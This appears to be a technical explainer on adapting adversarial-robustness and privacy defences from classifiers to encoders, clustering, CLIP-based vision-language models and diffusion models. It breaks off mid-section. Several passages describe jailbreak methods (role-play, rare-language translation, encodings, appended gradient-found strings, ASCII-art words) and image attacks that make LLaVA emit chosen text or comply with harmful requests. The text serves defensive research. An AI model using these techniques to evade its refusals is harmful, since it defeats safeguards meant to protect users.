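# Applying evasion and privacy defences built for classifiers to generative and unsupervised models

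## Which parts of a classifier defence depend on labels?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine-learning models, and of defences against them. Evasion and privacy attacks are two of its main subjects. In an evasion attack, someone changes the input of a trained model so that the model behaves wrongly. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier report a speed limit. In a privacy attack, someone uses a trained model or its outputs to learn about the training data, such as whether it included a particular patient's record.

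Researchers developed most of the defences for classifiers, which assign each input one of a few labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) observed in *SoK*, an early survey of the field, that work on security and privacy had mostly dealt with supervised learning, particularly classification, although the same problems arise for other kinds of model. Many models now in wide use write text, make images or convert inputs into lists of numbers for other programs, and their training data often have no labels. Whether a defence still works on such a model depends on how the defence uses labels.

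### Models and attacks

In supervised learning, each training example comes with a label that gives the right answer. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, developers of a malware detector collect program files, each labelled malicious or benign, and the model learns to sort new files into those classes. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels. Their example is a set of network traffic recordings, from which a model extracts a pattern of normal activity. An intrusion detector can then flag traffic that departs from that pattern. Clustering, which groups data points by similarity, is also unsupervised. Encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other models to use, are often unsupervised too, as are autoencoders, which compress an input and then rebuild it.

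A generative model produces new content that resembles its training data. Examples include the language models behind chatbots; generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by competing with a second network; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step until an image or other sample remains. The categories of generative model, unsupervised model and classifier overlap. A language model trains on unlabelled text by predicting the next word, so its targets come from the text itself, and a developer can use the same model as a classifier, for example to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones.

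*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) vocabulary for the field, divides AI systems into predictive and generative ones. It puts unsupervised learning on the predictive side, with classification and regression, so this division does not separate labelled from unlabelled training. Its index of attacks lists evasion only under predictive AI. Under generative AI it lists prompt injection (smuggling instructions into the text that a model processes), "misaligned outputs" and misuse. This is weak evidence that evasion has no meaning for generators, because NIST's announcement of the document names evasion among the attacks on generative systems, and a June 2025 note to the document records an error on the page where the index begins. The glossary also defines an adversarial example as a modified input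 that causes "misclassification or misbehavior", which is broad enough to cover attacks on chatbots. The vocabulary is less helpful for clustering, because the attacks on clustering that it describes are poisoning attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

An attacker evades the malware detector by altering a malicious file until the model marks it benign, while making sure the file still does its damage. To evade the traffic monitor, an attacker would shape an intrusion to fit the pattern of normal activity that the monitor has learned. The typical attack on a chatbot is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse.

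Privacy attacks transfer between types of model more easily. In membership inference, the attacker uses a model or its outputs to decide whether a given record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a common method that takes little compute. Training lowers the loss (a measure of the model's error) on the training records, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever a record's loss is below the average training loss. The loss need not involve a label, so an autoencoder's reconstruction error would also work. The earliest membership inference attack used summary statistics of genomic data and needed no model. Generative models can also leak training data more directly. An attacker who types the opening words of a training document into a language model may get back the real email addresses or phone numbers that followed them.

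### The label in adversarial training

Ordinary supervised training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where x is an input and y its correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an adversary alter each input first, and trained against the worst alteration:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|v\|\le r} L(\theta,\,x+v,\,y)\right]$$

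Here v is the change to the input, 𝒟 is the distribution the data come from, and the radius r is the largest change the defence considers, in some stated distance. For images, Mądry and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the change within the radius that gives the highest loss on a labelled image. The outer minimisation trains the model on the results of the attack, choosing the parameters that make this worst loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible.

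For a deep network, the inner problem is too hard to solve exactly because the loss has many separate peaks within the radius. Mądry and colleagues search for a high peak using projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the radius and repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moving back within the radius whenever a step goes outside it. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label.

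If the true worst loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the model. PGD finds a high loss but can't guarantee that it is the highest, so the evidence that it comes close enough is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conceded that isolated points with higher loss could still exist, but conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients would not find them. Their best network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they ran, and their best for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%. Against weaker attackers without direct access to the networks, the same models scored above 95% and 64%.

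Adversarial training therefore does not prove robustness to attacks that nobody has tried. A better search may find a peak in the loss that PGD missed, and the training never included changes just larger than r or changes that are small only by some other measure of distance. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) likewise states that training with adversarial examples carries no robustness guarantee against novel kinds of attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that designed attacks to suit 13 published defences against evasion and got past all of them. They still count adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up, though it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. A certificate adds a proof that no change within the radius, however it is found, alters a stated property of the output. Randomized smoothing, which takes the majority answer over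 many noisy copies of an input, is one way to obtain a certificate.

The loss compares the model's answer with the label y, and the attacker succeeds when the predicted class changes. The formula also uses the same y for x and x + v, which makes sense only if the change v leaves the right answer the same. Adding one stroke to a handwritten 1 may turn it into a 7, and a model that then answers 7 is right, although the formula would score it as wrong. A small radius is meant to exclude such cases, which is why Mądry and colleagues want the set of allowed changes to capture what people perceive as similar images.

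A classifier's threat model, which defines what an attacker may do and what counts as success, assumes that a small change to the input leaves the right answer unchanged. Without labels, finding another loss is easier than deciding what should stay the same when there is no right answer.

### Differential privacy contains no labels

Differential privacy (DP) starts from a computation on a dataset. Let M be a randomised computation, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

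$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Including a record in the data can raise the probability of any outcome its owner might worry about by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small slack δ. Since D and D′ can swap places, the same limit applies to removing the record. The factor is about 1.11 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε = 1.

The definition limits membership inference directly. If δ = 0 and an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the dataset, no analysis of the result can justify more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) confidence that it was. That limit is 52% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. For large ε it is close to 100%, so it guarantees almost nothing. Vassilev and colleagues note that practitioners often settle for large values, and cite ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US census release, where the factor e^ε exceeds 300 million. The actual leakage may be far smaller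 than this worst case allows, but the formula alone does not show that.

The meaning of a given ε depends on the privacy unit (what counts as a record) and on what "differ in a single record" means. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (2023) points out that for text the unit could be a token (a word or piece of a word), a sentence or a whole document, and that these lead to very different guarantees. Some work defines differing as adding or removing one record, while other work defines it as replacing one record with another. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so a bound of ε for adding or removing guarantees only 2ε for replacing, with a larger δ.

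The inequality does not contain a label, a loss or a correct answer. The records can be labelled photographs, unlabelled photographs or DNA profiles, and M can be the training of a classifier, a clustering procedure or a simple count. For a generative model, M is the training algorithm and its result is the trained generator. Under DP's post-processing rule, computing something from a DP result alone cannot weaken the guarantee. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* applies this rule to synthetic data, so images or texts sampled from a generator with an (ε, δ) guarantee carry the same guarantee with respect to the training records.

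### What evasion can mean without labels

Evasion defences need more adaptation. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) studied the problem for encoders in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, after finding that earlier work on robust encoders had always measured robustness on a labelled classification task. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted class, but an embedding usually moves a little whenever the input does, and the distance it moves has no natural unit. A distance of 0.5 may be trivial for one encoder and large for another, and some regions of a single encoder's embedding space are more crowded than others.

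Their solution is to compare the movement with the positions of other samples. Let f be the encoder and d a measure of distance between embeddings. Among all inputs within radius r of x, let x̂ be the one whose embedding lies farthest from that of x. The breakaway risk is

$$\Pr_{x,x'}\big[\,d(f(\hat{x}),f(x'))<d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))\,\big],$$

the probability that the worst altered version of x ends up closer to a different, randomly drawn sample x′ than to x itself. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also define an overlap risk. Change x′ within the radius so that its embedding comes as close as possible to that of x, and change x in the same way towards x′. The overlap risk is the probability that the altered x′ is now nearer to the embedding of the original x than the altered x is. When that happens, the encoder has confused two samples that have nothing to do with each other.

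A change in an embedding matters because it can change the output of a classifier that uses it. Petrov and Kwiatkowska illustrate this with what they call an impersonation attack. A company builds a private classifier on top of a public encoder. The attacker cannot see the classifier but can download the encoder, and he adjusts a photograph of a cat until its embedding nearly matches that of a dog. The picture still looks like a cat to people, but the classifier receives only the embedding, so it labels the picture a dog.

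They still rely partly on the classifier's assumption. They take r to be small enough that the altered input means the same as the original, and they assume that it should then stay closer to the original than to any other sample, even a very similar one. This seems safe for faint changes to a photograph's pixels, but less so for tabular data, where a small change to one number, such as a drug dose, could matter a great deal.

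For an autoencoder, evasion can mean that a small change to the input produces a large change in the reconstruction. Unlike a class label, which should be invariant to small input changes, a reconstruction should be equivariant, meaning that it changes in step with the input. A definition of evasion therefore has to specify how much change is too much. If the autoencoder serves as an anomaly detector that flags inputs it reconstructs badly, the attacker instead looks for an abnormal input that it reconstructs well.

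For clustering, the natural definition of a successful evasion is that a point switches cluster. If the cluster centres stay fixed after training, this closely resembles the classifier's case, with the cluster number in place of the class. But clustering has no outside standard, such as a label, to show which cluster is right. Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and a point moves from 4.9 to 5.1. It has switched cluster, but it was hardly a clear member of either. Whether the switch is a failure depends on what people use the clusters for.

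In the attacks discussed so far, a small change to an innocent input gives a bad result. A jailbreak, which tries to make a generator produce forbidden content, may instead start with a request that is already harmful and that the model should refuse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats adversarial images and jailbreaks as parts of one subject, but it describes a jailbreak as a prompt designed to elicit objectionable content, with no limit on the size of a change. The techniques in Vassilev and colleagues include asking the model to play a role, translating the request into a less common language, writing it in a computer encoding, and appending a string of characters found by gradient search. Only the appended string looks much like the older attacks on images, and even there the attacker doesn't need to keep it inconspicuous.

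Part of the classifier's assumption of invariance still applies to chatbots. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker replaces a forbidden word with a picture of that word drawn in keyboard characters. A chatbot that refuses the plain version may answer the drawn one. The researchers set the distance in meaning between the two prompts at exactly zero and conclude that the chatbot should treat them alike. This invariance depends on distance in meaning, and the two prompts would be far apart if distance were counted in characters. The output also needs a kind of label, because someone has to decide whether it is forbidden. In automated attacks, a separate judge model often makes that decision, so the measured success rate also depends on the judge's errors.

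### Three tests of transfer

A defence built for classifiers must meet three conditions before anyone can rely on it for another kind of model, and meeting one does not guarantee meeting the others. Its definition must make sense without labels, its algorithm must still run, and the proof or measured robustness it provides must cover the harm that people care about.

The usual definition of adversarial training does not apply to an encoder, because an encoder predicts no class. Under Petrov and Kwiatkowska's definitions, the algorithm needs only a modest change. The attack increases the distance between embeddings instead of the classification loss. The distance from an input to itself is zero and gives the attack no direction to move in, so the attack starts from a slightly noisy copy. Whether the resulting robustness matters depends on what others build on the encoder.

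The definition of DP does not involve labels, but Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method for training with DP, needs them because it counts votes for each class. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* describes how the owner of sensitive data splits them into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the label of each example in a public dataset, the owner adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the noisy results. One person's record can influence only one teacher, so it can move only one vote from one class to another, which is why a limited amount of noise is enough. DP-SGD, which limits each record's contribution to the training gradients and adds noise, needs a loss but no labels.

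Relevance to the harm is the easiest test to overlook, because a defence can be mathematically correct and still fail it. In property inference, the attacker wants a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. Vassilev and colleagues report that several attempts to prevent this with differential privacy (DP) had negative results, and that DP gives no guarantee against model extraction, the theft of the model. DP limits the influence of any one record, but these attacks seek information that doesn't depend on any one record. A certificate for a chatbot could have a similar problem. Even a sound proof that changing ten characters can't turn a refusal into an answer wouldn't stop an attacker from rewriting the whole prompt.

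## How well does adversarial training protect encoders, autoencoders and clustering?

Adversarial training can do without labels if the model's own output serves as the target. For each input x, an attack searches the changes v within the radius r for the one that moves the embedding f(x) furthest. A training step then adjusts the encoder so that the altered input lands closer to the original's embedding:

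$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|v\|\le r}\|f(x+v)-f(x)\|^2\right]$$

If this objective is used alone, an encoder can reach zero loss by giving every input the same embedding, which makes the embeddings useless. Training therefore also needs something to keep the embeddings of different inputs apart, such as comparisons with other images, an existing encoder to imitate, or the task of rebuilding the input.

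### Contrastive training

Contrastive learning keeps inputs apart by comparing each image with others. It makes two random variants of an image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings while giving other images different ones. For an embedding z, its partner z⁺ and the embeddings z⁻ of other images, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_{z^-}e^{s(z,z^-)/\tau}}$$

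where s is cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) and the constant τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, attacked the contrastive loss instead of the classification loss. Their attack changes an image's pixels to move its embedding away from that of another variant of the same image and towards those of other images. Training then treats the attacked image as one more variant of the original.

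To measure accuracy, they froze the encoder and used labelled images to train a single linear layer on top of it. On CIFAR10, ordinary contrastive training gave 91.25% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.63% under attack at a radius of 8/255, meaning the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The adversarial version scored 83.71% and 40.27%. Standard adversarial training with labels scored 81.63% and 44.50% on the same type of network, so the encoder trained without labels came close to it under attack.

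The result depended on the attack's loss during training. When Kim and colleagues trained with an attack that only minimised cosine similarity, with no comparison to other images, accuracy under attack fell to 9.30%. The label-free encoder did better than the supervised one against some kinds of change that neither was trained on. When the attacker could move the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, its accuracy was 63.82%, compared with 59.26% for the supervised encoder, but it was the less accurate of the two at a distance of 0.25.

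Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, used the same idea to pre-train a network for supervised adversarial training. They applied the contrastive loss to a clean pair of variants and to an attacked pair, and added the two losses. After further adversarial training with all the CIFAR10 labels, the network scored 82.19% on clean images and 52.82% under attack. A network that started from random weights scored 79.90% and 49.36%. The benefit was much larger when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels, accuracy under attack was 50.67%, compared with 30.46% for an earlier method without this pre-training. These figures show that label-free training is a good start for a robust classifier, but they don't measure how much protection it gives on its own, because the later training was adversarial too.

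### Robust CLIP encoders

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. To classify an image without further training, a user embeds a phrase such as "A photo of a cat" for each class and picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, pass images through CLIP's image encoder before a language model processes the result. Attacking or repairing that encoder can therefore affect many systems.

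Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a repair called FARE, which uses the original encoder to keep different inputs apart. Let f₀ be the original encoder, which stays frozen, and f the copy in training. The loss for an image is

$$L(x)=\max_{\|v\|\le r}\|f(x+v)-f_0(x)\|^2 .$$

The allowed changes include no change at all, so a small loss also means f(x) stays close to f₀(x) on clean images. Other software can then use the new encoder without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that moving an image's embedding by a distance m changes its cosine similarity to any text by at most 2m divided by the length of the longer of the two embeddings, old and new. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away, no similarity changes by more than 0.1.

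FARE trains CLIP's encoder on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, without using the labels. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The paper compares FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains the same encoder to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on 13 other image collections.

| Image encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
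|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is its accuracy on clean images. When both are trained at 2/255, FARE loses about 6 points on average and TeCoA loses 13. At 4/255, the losses are 12 and 19 points. Some datasets have much larger losses. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% for FARE trained at 4/255. TeCoA was more accurate on ImageNet itself, as one would expect, since it was trained on the ImageNet labels.

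The new encoder also protected LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to make LLaVA produce a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They tested six target sentences, with 25 images for each. Every attempt succeeded with the original encoder, but none did with FARE trained at 4/255, even after 10,000 steps of search per image at that radius.

The results for jailbreaks were less clear. Images altered by up to 16/255 got LLaVA to comply with 24 of 40 harmful requests when it used the original encoder, and with 15 when it used FARE. With unaltered images, the figures were 12 and 13. FARE prevented most of the extra compliance caused by the altered images, but it couldn't make LLaVA refuse requests that its language model had never learned to refuse. When images were altered by up to 64/255, far beyond the training radius, LLaVA with FARE complied with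 23 requests. This test was preliminary and may overestimate robustness.

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) extended the method to text by training CLIP's text encoder to keep its embedding steady when an attacker changes one character. Changing one character can turn a word into a different word, and the embedding should then change too, so they excluded training changes that created new English words. Without this restriction, their strongest training attack cut clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%. With both encoders robust, CLIP scored 72.6% on clean ImageNet pictures and 46.0% under attack at 2/255, compared with 76.4% and 0.0% for the original. On a news-sorting task, it scored 78.0% on clean text and 63.2% with one character changed, compared with 74.4% and 44.7%. They did not test an attacker who changes both the image and the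 text.

A comparison in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) was less favourable to FARE. Xing, Wang and colleagues proposed AdvFLYP, which trains the image encoder to match attacked web images with their captions, much as CLIP was originally trained on clean ones. It needs no class labels, although the captions carry similar information. The researchers retrained the rival methods on a smaller CLIP model at a radius of 1/255, and tested them on 14 image collections with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

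| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 3.06 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 21.92 | 20.97 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.77 | 32.17 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 37.93 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.84 | 39.15 | 37.74 |

FARE again kept the most clean accuracy of the robust methods, but here it was the weakest of the four under PGD. Its ranking against TeCoA differs from the 2024 results, which used a larger encoder and ten attack steps during training instead of two, so neither ranking holds in general. TGA-ZSR, which uses the text of the correct class to steer the encoder towards the relevant parts of an image, was nearly as accurate as AdvFLYP under PGD but had almost no accuracy left under AutoAttack. Testing it only with PGD would have greatly overstated its robustness. AdvFLYP kept some robustness under AutoAttack, but only against small perturbations. At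 4/255, its accuracy was 3.98%.

FARE's loss also limits how robust the encoder can become, because it keeps the encoder close to CLIP's original embeddings. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, dropped this constraint. They took image encoders adversarially trained on very large collections of captioned images, an approach that *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had also compared with FARE, and trained LLaVA's other parts to work with them. Under strong attacks, LLaVA did better with these encoders than with encoders kept compatible with CLIP, by an average of 28 points on CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with human ones, and by 11.7% in question-answering accuracy.

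Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the whole of LLaVA. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, it made results worse on both clean and attacked images. With a robust encoder, it added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% in question-answering accuracy. Swapping the encoder takes far less compute than retraining the rest of the system, and it remains in use. For example, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and replaces the original with the fine-tuned version.

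### What a classifier inherits from its encoder

Suppose that no change within the radius moves an encoder's embedding by more than 0.2, and that someone builds a linear classifier on top. The classifier gives class k the score w_k · f(x) + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant, and it picks the class with the highest score. When the input changes by v, the gap between the scores of classes a and b changes by

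$$\big|(w_a-w_b)\cdot\big(f(x+v)-f(x)\big)\big|\ \le\ \|w_a-w_b\|\,\|f(x+v)-f(x)\| .$$

The inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors of given lengths is largest when they point the same way. If the weight vectors of the two classes differ by a vector of length 3, the gap changes by at most 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If class a leads by 1 on an image, it still leads by at least 0.4 after any allowed change. A lead of 0.5 could fall to −0.1, which would change the prediction. The prediction may still hold, since the embedding might not be able to move in the direction that reduces the lead most. With more than two classes, the leading class's margin over each rival has to pass the same check.

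The developer of a public encoder can supply only the 0.2, because whoever builds the classifier determines the weights and margins. Two classifiers on the same encoder can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

Adversarial training estimates the limit of 0.2 but doesn't prove it. Suppose the highest FARE loss that an attack finds for an image is 0.01. The attacked and clean embeddings then each lie within 0.1 of the original encoder's embedding, so they are at most 0.2 apart. If a better attack found a loss of 0.04, the limit would be 0.4, the gap could change by 1.2, and a margin of 1 would no longer be enough to guarantee protection. TGA-ZSR's collapse under AutoAttack shows that such estimates can be far off.

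A Lipschitz bound can prove a limit on how far an attack moves an embedding. An encoder has Lipschitz constant K if the distance between the embeddings of any two inputs is at most K times the distance between the inputs. With K = 2, no attack within a radius of 0.1 can move the embedding by more than 0.2. For a network made of simple layers, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K. In Euclidean distance, a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

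The product is often much too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can and in the same direction. Five layers with a constant of 2 give K = 32, even if the whole network never stretches anything by more than a factor of 3. High-dimensional inputs also require a smaller K. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each can change by 4/255, on a scale where the full range is 1, the image can move by a Euclidean distance of about 6.1. To prove that the encoding moves by at most 0.2, K must then be about 0.033, so the encoder would have to place two photographs that are 100 apart within 3.3 of each other. Developers can constrain the layers during training to get a small K, but this makes the encoder less able to separate images that really differ.

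*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses randomized smoothing to prove a bound on the cosine similarity between clean and attacked embeddings. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that proofs of robustness apply most naturally to single components such as an encoder, and that proving the robustness of a whole system that generates text remains difficult.

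### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns each input into a probability distribution over codes, usually described by a mean and a variance for each number in the code. The decoder rebuilds the input from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, which keeps the codes for different inputs apart, and penalises distributions that stray far from a fixed reference called the prior.

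Because a VAE samples its codes randomly, the decoder receives slightly different codes for the same input and learns to give similar outputs for nearby codes. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) notes that earlier experiments had found VAEs more robust than autoencoders without this randomness, but that no theory explained why. However, the randomness does little to control the encoder, so a small change to an image can still move its code to a region that belongs to a different image, and the decoder then reconstructs that image instead.

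Penalising the distance between the code distributions of an input x and its worst-case altered version x + v can make the encoder smoother. This is label-free adversarial training with distributions instead of single embeddings, so its robustness is also measured rather than proven.

Another defence is to correct the code after the attack. The decoder and the prior determine which codes are probable for a given input, so a sampling procedure can start from the encoder's output and move step by step towards more probable codes. If the altered image looks nearly the same as the original, codes near the original's should explain it better than the code the attacker chose. The correction needs no retraining, but it takes extra computation for every input. It also depends on the decoder being sound and the sampling running long enough to escape the bad code.

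A VAE's reconstruction varies randomly even when the input does not, which complicates certification. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* therefore defines a VAE as robust to a given change in the input if its reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a chosen tolerance. The paper derives a bound on the size of change that a VAE can withstand at a particular input. The bound depends on the encoder's variance and on its Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the code changes with each number in the input. The Jacobian describes the encoder only near one input, so the bound cannot be fixed in advance for all inputs.

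In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) replaced these local rates with Lipschitz constants. Leaving the randomness aside, if the encoder's constant is 2 and the decoder's is 3, an input change of 0.1 moves the reconstruction by at most 0.6. Their bounds give the smallest input change that could move a reconstruction by more than the allowed amount. A developer chooses the level of robustness, then trains a VAE whose constants guarantee it. In their experiments, these VAEs also resisted actual attacks better than standard ones. A reconstruction should change in step with its input, as should the output of a diffusion model. The guarantee suits reconstructions because it limits this change without requiring it to be zero.

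Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, instead certified a VAE's estimate of how probable an input is, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability. An attacker may try to change a normal input so that the model rates it as very improbable. They derived a value that the estimate cannot fall below after any change within the radius, and trained the VAE to make that value as high as possible. On simple examples, their models were substantially more robust than ordinary ones. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) also trains against a bound on the worst case over a region of inputs, with uses such as wireless networks in mind.

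If the VAE serves as an anomaly detector that flags improbable inputs, Condessa and Kolter's lower bound on the likelihood estimate can prevent false alarms, because it keeps a normal input from looking improbable. It does not stop an intruder from making an abnormal input look probable. Preventing that would require an upper bound on the estimate.

### Clustering, PCA and anomaly detection

A clustering algorithm often computes the clusters from the same points it sorts, so changing one point can change the cluster assigned to other, unchanged points. By contrast, a classifier's answer for one input doesn't depend on the other inputs it receives.

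K-means, a common clustering algorithm, searches for the division into clusters that minimises the sum of squared distances from each point to the mean of its cluster. Suppose three points on a line, at 0, 5 and 10.1, are to be divided into two clusters. Grouping 0 with 5 gives a sum of 12.5 and grouping 5 with 10.1 gives about 13.0, so the best division puts 5 with 0. If the last point moves from 10.1 to 9.9, the second sum falls to about 12.0, and the best division now puts 5 with 9.9, even though the point at 5 has not moved.

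*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) calls such points spill-over adversarial samples. It proves that they can exist for k-means and presents an attack that needs no knowledge of the clustering algorithm's inner workings. The attack produced several of them on every dataset and algorithm tested, but it assumes that straight boundaries can separate the clusters. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) drops this assumption and uses a genetic algorithm, which improves its changes to the data over successive generations.

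Single-linkage clustering has a more obvious weakness. It merges clusters according to the distance between their closest members, so a few points placed across a gap can join two large groups. If it merges clusters less than 3 apart, three evenly spaced points can bridge a gap of 10. Biggio, Ariu and Pillai (2018), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, showed on malware samples and handwritten digits that adding a relatively small percentage of attack points could badly disrupt the whole clustering. They also found that an attacker could hide some attack samples inside existing clusters.

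Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data by the directions in which they vary most, and one point can change those directions too. If five points lie at (1, 0), five at (−1, 0) and one at (0, 0), all the variation is horizontal, and so is the first component. Moving the last point to (0, 4) raises the vertical variation to 14.5, above the horizontal variation of 10. The first component becomes vertical, and the ten unmoved points all get the same position on it.

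An anomaly detector that flags points far from the first component would now score the moved point as normal and the other ten as less normal than before. The point had to move up by more than 3.3 to cause this, which is a large distance for data with a spread of 1. When one direction clearly dominates, changes much smaller than the spread of the data have little effect on PCA.

The simplest protection is to fit the model on trusted data and then freeze it. Each new point then affects only its own result, and the remaining risk is ordinary evasion, which simple geometry can limit. With fixed centres c₁ and c₂, a point z in the first cluster has to move at least

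$$\frac{\|z-c_2\|^2-\|z-c_1\|^2}{2\,\|c_1-c_2\|}$$

to reach the boundary with the second. For centres at 0 and 10 and a point at 4.9, the distance is 0.1. If the clustering works on embeddings that move by at most 0.2, every point more than 0.2 from all its boundaries keeps its cluster. As with a classifier, this is a certificate only if there is a proof of the 0.2.

A similar calculation works for frozen anomaly detectors. For PCA, the distance between a point and its reconstruction changes by no more than the distance the point moves. For an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder together have Lipschitz constant K, an input change of size r alters the reconstruction error by at most (1 + K)r. With K = 1, r = 0.1 and an alarm threshold of 2, an abnormal input with an error of 2.3 still triggers the alarm after any change of size r or less, while one with an error of 2.15 might not. This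 bound offers little protection against an intruder who can redesign the whole attack, because the resulting input change need not be small.

Freezing isn't possible when the goal is to find groups in new, untrusted data, so the algorithm has to limit each point's influence. A median does this better than a mean. If the points 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 1 and 1,000, the median stays at 1 while the mean jumps from 1 to about 334. Differential privacy also limits each point's influence. With a small ε, the distribution of the computed cluster centres stays almost the same however an attacker changes one point. Both protections weaken as the attacker controls more points, and neither stops an altered point from landing in the wrong cluster.

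## Why does adversarial training need a different objective in diffusion models?

The network inside a diffusion model predicts noise. In training, a program mixes an image x₀ with random noise n, and the network has to estimate n from the mixture. At step t, the mixture is

$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,n$$

where a_t is the weight of the image, b_t is the weight of the noise, and their squares add up to 1. The first steps are almost all image and the last is almost pure noise. Training minimises the squared error ‖g(x_t, t) − n‖², where g is the network's prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over 1,000 steps.

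Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. A diffusion model's noise prediction should instead change with the input, because keeping it the same leaves the attacker's change in the image. For example, an image made of a single number might have x₀ = 2, with an image weight of 0.8, a noise weight of 0.6 and noise of 0.5. The network receives 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. If an attacker adds 0.2 to the noise, the network receives 2.02. If it still predicts 0.5, removing that noise gives (2.02 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 2.15. If it predicts 0.7, the result is (2.02 − 0.6 × 0.7)/0.8 = 2, which is the original image.

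The predicted noise should therefore be equivariant, rising by 0.2 when the actual noise rises by 0.2, so that the clean image it implies can be invariant. In *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) tried both rules. They measured image quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. On CIFAR10, ordinary training scored 7.2 and training with the invariance rule scored 356.9. On a simpler set of butterfly pictures, the invariance rule did less damage as they reduced its weight in the loss.

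### Training with an equivariance penalty

Briglia and colleagues keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty:

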